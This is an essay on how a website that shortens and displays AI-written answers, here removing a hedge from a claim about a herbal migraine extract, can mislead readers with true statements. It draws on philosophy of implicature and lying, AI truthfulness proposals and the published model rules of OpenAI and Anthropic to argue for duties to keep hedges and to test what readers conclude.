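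The migraine reader asked whether the extract works, so they will take a sentence about people having fewer migraines to mean that the extract was probably the cause. Otherwise, the sentence wouldn't answer their question. They will also assume that a health website would mention any known serious doubt. These assumptions lead the reader to an unjustified conclusion even though the sentence is true.

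Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, without contradicting what came before. The model had done this with "but the difference could be due to chance", and the website's software removed those words. The linked report can't cancel the implicature for people who never open it. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't help much, because the sentence is true and the notice warns readers that it may be false.

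The large type and top position fit Grice's theory less well, since he was explaining what speakers mean by their words. Readers may still reason in a similar way and assume that the website's operators wouldn't feature a claim they doubted.

Philosophers usually distinguish lying, which involves stating something you believe is false, from misleading someone with a true statement. Many people think misleading is less bad, but Jennifer Saul concludes in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that choosing to mislead instead of lying does not usually make the act any better, although it can in special settings such as a courtroom. In one of her examples, a man cooks with peanut oil for a guest, knowing she has a deadly peanut allergy. When the guest asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, he truthfully answers that he didn't, which seems no better than lying.

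One argument for treating misleading as less serious than lying is that the listener draws the false conclusion and so shares responsibility for it. This is plausible when the listener could have noticed an evasive answer and asked again. But readers of the migraine page can't see that anything is missing, and the text box gives them no way to ask.

Saul's cook wanted to deceive his guest, whereas the website's staff may only have wanted a tidy page. If so, their fault is closer to negligence. It becomes more serious if a survey shows that most readers wrongly believe the extract works and the managers keep the display because it attracts visitors, since they are then knowingly misleading people.

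### Whose statement the reader sees

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that current models do not make assertions, which may weaken the case for holding the model itself responsible for honesty. In their view, an asserter's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the people the asserter deals with must be able to sanction the asserter. The second requirement reflects their view that assertion is a social practice in which people who break the rules can be held to account.

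According to Butlin and Viebahn, a language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement because its output has no descriptive function. Further training for correctness may give the output one, but the model still can't be sanctioned. Users can give bad answers a thumbs-down, which may affect later training, but the company decides what to do with those ratings, so users sanction the model only indirectly, if at all.

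Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertion, in which one party speaks for another. When a press officer reads out a company's statement, the company is making the claim. By analogy, the health website could be making claims through its software.

The analogy is imperfect because a company usually decides what its press officer will announce, but nobody at the website decided to make a claim about this extract. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), reject proxy assertion as a general account of chatbots. They propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", which, like children's early utterances, have some but not all features of assertion.

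Assigning responsibility for the migraine page does not require settling this debate. Readers saw a sentence that the model never wrote. The website chose a rule for shortening answers and published the results under its own name, much as Google did with the summary that the Munich court treated as Google's own statement.

A person can also mislead others without asserting anything. A shop that hangs a "half price" sign over full-price shoes misleads its customers, even if every shoe has the correct price on its sole. The correct price, like the trial report behind the link, is available to anyone who looks, but the shop has given people a reason not to look.

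### Truthful models or careful companies

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose standards for what AI systems state. Their main target is the "negligent falsehood", a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. They prefer this standard to one based on honesty, which would require a system to state only what it believes. A system's beliefs are hard to discover, and training that rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood could produce a system that believes the falsehood.

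Under this standard, an evaluator judges the statement itself rather than the harm it causes or how any particular listener reacts to it, because tracing a statement's effects is expensive and some people never learn that they were deceived.

The migraine page would probably pass, because both the original sentence and the shortened one are true. Evans and colleagues would also like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements, but they consider this too vague to enforce for now.

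Even their narrower standard depends partly on the display. They note that a claim that is more likely true than not could still be unacceptable if the system made it sound much more certain than it was. A bold heading or a missing "may" can make a claim sound more certain. An evaluator who checks the model's original text could therefore approve a statement that fails the standard in the form readers see.

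If the website's software had instead written "The extract prevents migraines", the standard would clearly apply. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer or the "principal" (whoever instructed the system) responsible for a negligent falsehood, depending on which of them mostly caused it. Here that would be the website. They compare a complex AI system to a company that lies through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what other staff know to be false. If one company built most of a system, they suggest holding that company accountable for any falsehood the whole system could clearly have avoided. This would suit a search company that runs its own model and designs its own results page, but it is harder to apply when two companies share the work.

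Their definition of an AI "lie" is also useful here because it doesn't require an intention to deceive, only a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth. Page designs can be selected in a similar way. Suppose the website tries 20 layouts and keeps the one that attracts the most clicks. If readers prefer confident answers, that layout may hide doubt, although nobody chose it for that reason. The definition would have to include true statements selected in the same way to cover the migraine page.

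Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, start from the companies' conduct. They define "careless speech" as an answer to a factual question that appears authoritative and has at least one of several flaws, including factual errors, missing signs of uncertainty and missing context needed to interpret the answer correctly. An answer counts as authoritative if an average user would reasonably take it as true because of its form and content.

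The shortened migraine sentence meets this definition because it leaves out the uncertainty and the context. The large type also counts against the website, since it is part of the form. Wachter and colleagues blame careless speech on decisions by the companies that provide the models, because a model can't itself be careful or careless.

They argue that existing law misses most of the harm. Each misinformed reader may lose very little, while shared knowledge gets worse over many years. European law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly on particular professions and public bodies. They propose a new legal duty covering companies that provide language models and commercial applications built on them, so it could apply to both the developer and the health website. It would require companies to draw on varied sources, report publicly on how they make their models more truthful,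 and involve the public in that work. They also favour measures such as building fact-checking and confidence scores into the output, according to the University of Oxford (2024).

Part of their argument rests on a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", neither of which had any factual connection with him. The suggestions came from other people's searches, and Google had not promised that they were true. The court nevertheless accepted that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name. This supports the idea that a company can be responsible for the expectations its display creates. But the case concerned damage to a person's reputation, and Google had to act only after learning of the problem, so the ruling does not help someone who has a false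 belief about a herbal extract.

A company can meet the narrow standard that Evans and colleagues propose while still misleading people with true statements. The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose covers such statements, but they concede that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a particular output is careless speech, which would make the duty hard to enforce. Both groups also worry about giving any single authority the power to decide what is true. Some duties about display avoid this problem. An inspector can find out whether the website removed a hedge by comparing two sentences, without knowing whether the extract works.

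### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of their models

The leading AI companies publish rules for their models' behaviour, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

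Whether a website can override a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec depends on the rule's level. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the top levels. Users and developers (businesses that build products on the model) can explicitly override "user-level" principles. Guidelines are weaker still, since context alone can override them. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, pointed out that in an earlier version "Do not lie" was a user-level principle and "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October revision.

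If expressing uncertainty is a guideline, a website that asks for "short, confident answers" may get answers without any hedge. In the version published by OpenAI (2025), the company committed not to let customisation of its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. It encouraged outside developers to follow the same principle but did not require it.

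OpenAI defended this freedom by arguing that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. The argument may work for restrictions people notice, such as a chatbot's refusal to discuss a topic. It works poorly for a missing hedge, because readers can't see what the website removed and may even prefer the site that removes it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a stricter rule for the model's own statements. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, which includes creating a false impression with technically true statements or selective emphasis. It should also express no more and no less confidence than it has. Businesses that build on Claude can give it a different name and personality, limit its topics, or have it withhold some information. They can't have it deceive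 users in ways that harm their interests, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

Under these rules, the website could not tell Claude to write a misleading sentence about the extract, but it could ask for an honest answer and shorten it afterwards. If a second copy of Claude did the shortening, the rule against false impressions would give that copy a reason to keep the doubt. It is less clear how the rule applies there, though, because the second copy would be editing somebody else's text, often without knowing where the result will appear.

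Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as concerned with character and virtue, but neither approach controls what a product does with a finished answer. OpenAI acknowledged that a model used through its programming interface can't know how its output relates to what the end user sees. From its compliance tests, OpenAI reported improvements in honesty and transparency, and overall scores in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. But these tests examine only the model's replies, so they can't detect when a website later deletes a hedge.

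The developer could use its contracts to forbid deployers from presenting an uncertain medical answer as certain, and it could investigate complaints. But the deployer, which runs the website, would still learn of a problem first, so it has to take most of the responsibility.

### Keeping the hedges

A deployer could have a duty to pass on any doubt that would change what a reader should conclude. Under that duty, it could shorten or reword a hedge but not remove its meaning. Repeated AI rewriting tends to remove hedges early, so a deployer that uses software to shorten answers can't assume the hedges will remain.

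Removing a model's hedges can make readers judge its claims less accurately. As a hypothetical example, suppose the website answers 100 questions about remedies, with one claim per answer. The model states 60 claims plainly, and 80% of them are true. It hedges the other 40, and 25% of those are true. Readers who believe the plain claims and reject the hedged ones will judge 78 of the 100 correctly, because 48 of the plain claims are true and 30 of the hedged ones are false. If the website removes every hedge, readers can't tell the two groups apart, and those who believe everything will be right about only 58.

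Readers who know that the website removes hedges could lower their confidence in every claim to 58%, but they still couldn't tell which claims were doubtful.

Hedges and warnings also make people doubt true claims. Readers who reject all 40 hedged claims in this example avoid 30 false ones but also reject ten true ones. If the model hedged at random, the duty to keep hedges would do little good or even some harm. A deployer should therefore be free to drop a type of hedge if it has evidence that those hedges don't track errors, but not just because it wants the page to sound more confident.

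Too many caveats can also make readers ignore them, a problem Evans and colleagues compare to the long terms of service that almost nobody reads. They expect users to prefer systems that avoid excessive caveats, which would push developers to hedge only where it matters. But hedging can put users off, so commercial pressure could remove useful hedges along with useless ones.

The website's duty to keep the model's hedges also has to cover the instructions it gives the model. Otherwise, the website could avoid the duty by telling the model never to express doubt.

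One possible solution is to tell the model about the display. If the website's prompt included the 60-character limit, the model could write "One small trial: fewer migraines, maybe by chance," which keeps the doubt and takes only 50 characters. Models can increasingly make this kind of adjustment, and OpenAI's October revision added guidance on using context to understand what people want.

Telling the model how its output will be displayed is a good way for a deployer to meet its duty of honesty, but the duty remains the deployer's. The model can adapt only to the display the deployer describes, and the deployer may redesign the page next month. Another company's phone software may then shorten the output again, so someone still has to check the version readers see.

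### Signs of reliability that answers haven't earned

Another possible duty is to avoid adding signs of reliability unless correct answers are more likely to get them than wrong ones. A tick can meet this condition if it appears only after an editor has checked the claim, but not if it appears beside every answer. Large type at the top of the page also fails the condition if the website uses it for everything.

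Links need a stricter check than deployers might expect. An automated check of the literal sentence "People who took the extract had fewer migraines" would find that the trial report supports it, even though the report doesn't support what readers conclude from it. To justify the reassurance a link gives, the website would have to check the source against that likely conclusion as well. Readers are unlikely to do this themselves, since even faulty links did little to reduce trust in answers.

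Marketing can make a chatbot seem more reliable than it is before anyone sees an answer. Wachter and colleagues compared companies' chatbot advertising from 2023 and 2024 with the warnings they gave. Microsoft wrote that using the new Bing was "like having a research assistant", while warning elsewhere that its answers could be convincing but inaccurate. Google offered a button for double-checking Gemini's answers, but people who saw only the button had no reason to suspect that it might mark a web page as similar to an answer the page contradicted. Google explained this on its help page.

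Readers have some responsibility for checking what they read, especially before they act on medical information or repeat an accusation. Companies often reply that the responsibility lies with readers, but the website can prevent the mistake with far less work. If 100,000 people see the migraine sentence and each takes two minutes to check the report, they will spend more than 3,300 hours in total. One editor could restore the missing words in a few minutes. The website's advantage is smaller when software writes a new answer for every visitor, because no editor can read them all, but the website can still check the rule that shortens the answers.

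Readers can also take on more responsibility if the display helps them. Evans and colleagues describe how someone talking to a truthful AI system can ask it whether a day of independent research would change their mind about its answer. Readers can't ask this of a fixed box at the top of a page, but the website could add a way to do so.

Something has to appear at the top of every page, so a deployer can't avoid making something look important. It can reserve the most prominent display for answers that pass a check, and show ordinary search results for the rest. Readers would then get fewer instant answers, and many of the answers withheld would have been correct.

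### Testing what readers conclude

A deployer can't know whether it has met either duty until it sees how readers respond, so a third possible duty is to test displays. Companies already have a reason to test whether people like and trust a page. The migraine page might do very well on a test of trust because it is clear and confident and has a link. Adding the hedge would probably lower its score.

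A test of discernment would be a better guide, but in the migraine case it could still give the wrong result if it asked only whether the displayed sentence was accurate, because readers who said yes would be right. The website also has to ask readers what they concluded, for example whether they think the extract has been shown to prevent migraines.

Testing need not be expensive. Suppose 60% of readers draw the wrong conclusion from the current page. If a new design reduced this to 50%, a test with about 390 readers for each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A search company could run such tests routinely, and a small charity that could not test every page could use a layout that a larger organisation had tested and published. It would be reasonable to expect more from deployers with larger audiences or riskier topics.

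Companies may have little reason to test for discernment voluntarily. Wachter told the University of Oxford that current incentives favour limiting liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful. A company that runs the test may also discover that its most popular design misleads people. If a duty applied only to companies that knew of a problem, they could avoid it by not testing. Requiring the test removes that advantage.

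No display will suit every reader. "The difference could be due to chance" may be clear to a pharmacist, but another reader may take it to mean that the extract doesn't work. Averages can hide such differences, so deployers should report results separately for groups that are likely to read the page differently. If a design helps some readers and confuses others, the deployer has to weigh how many people are affected and how much harm each mistake would do. For example, wasting money on a useless extract is usually less serious than giving up a medicine that works.
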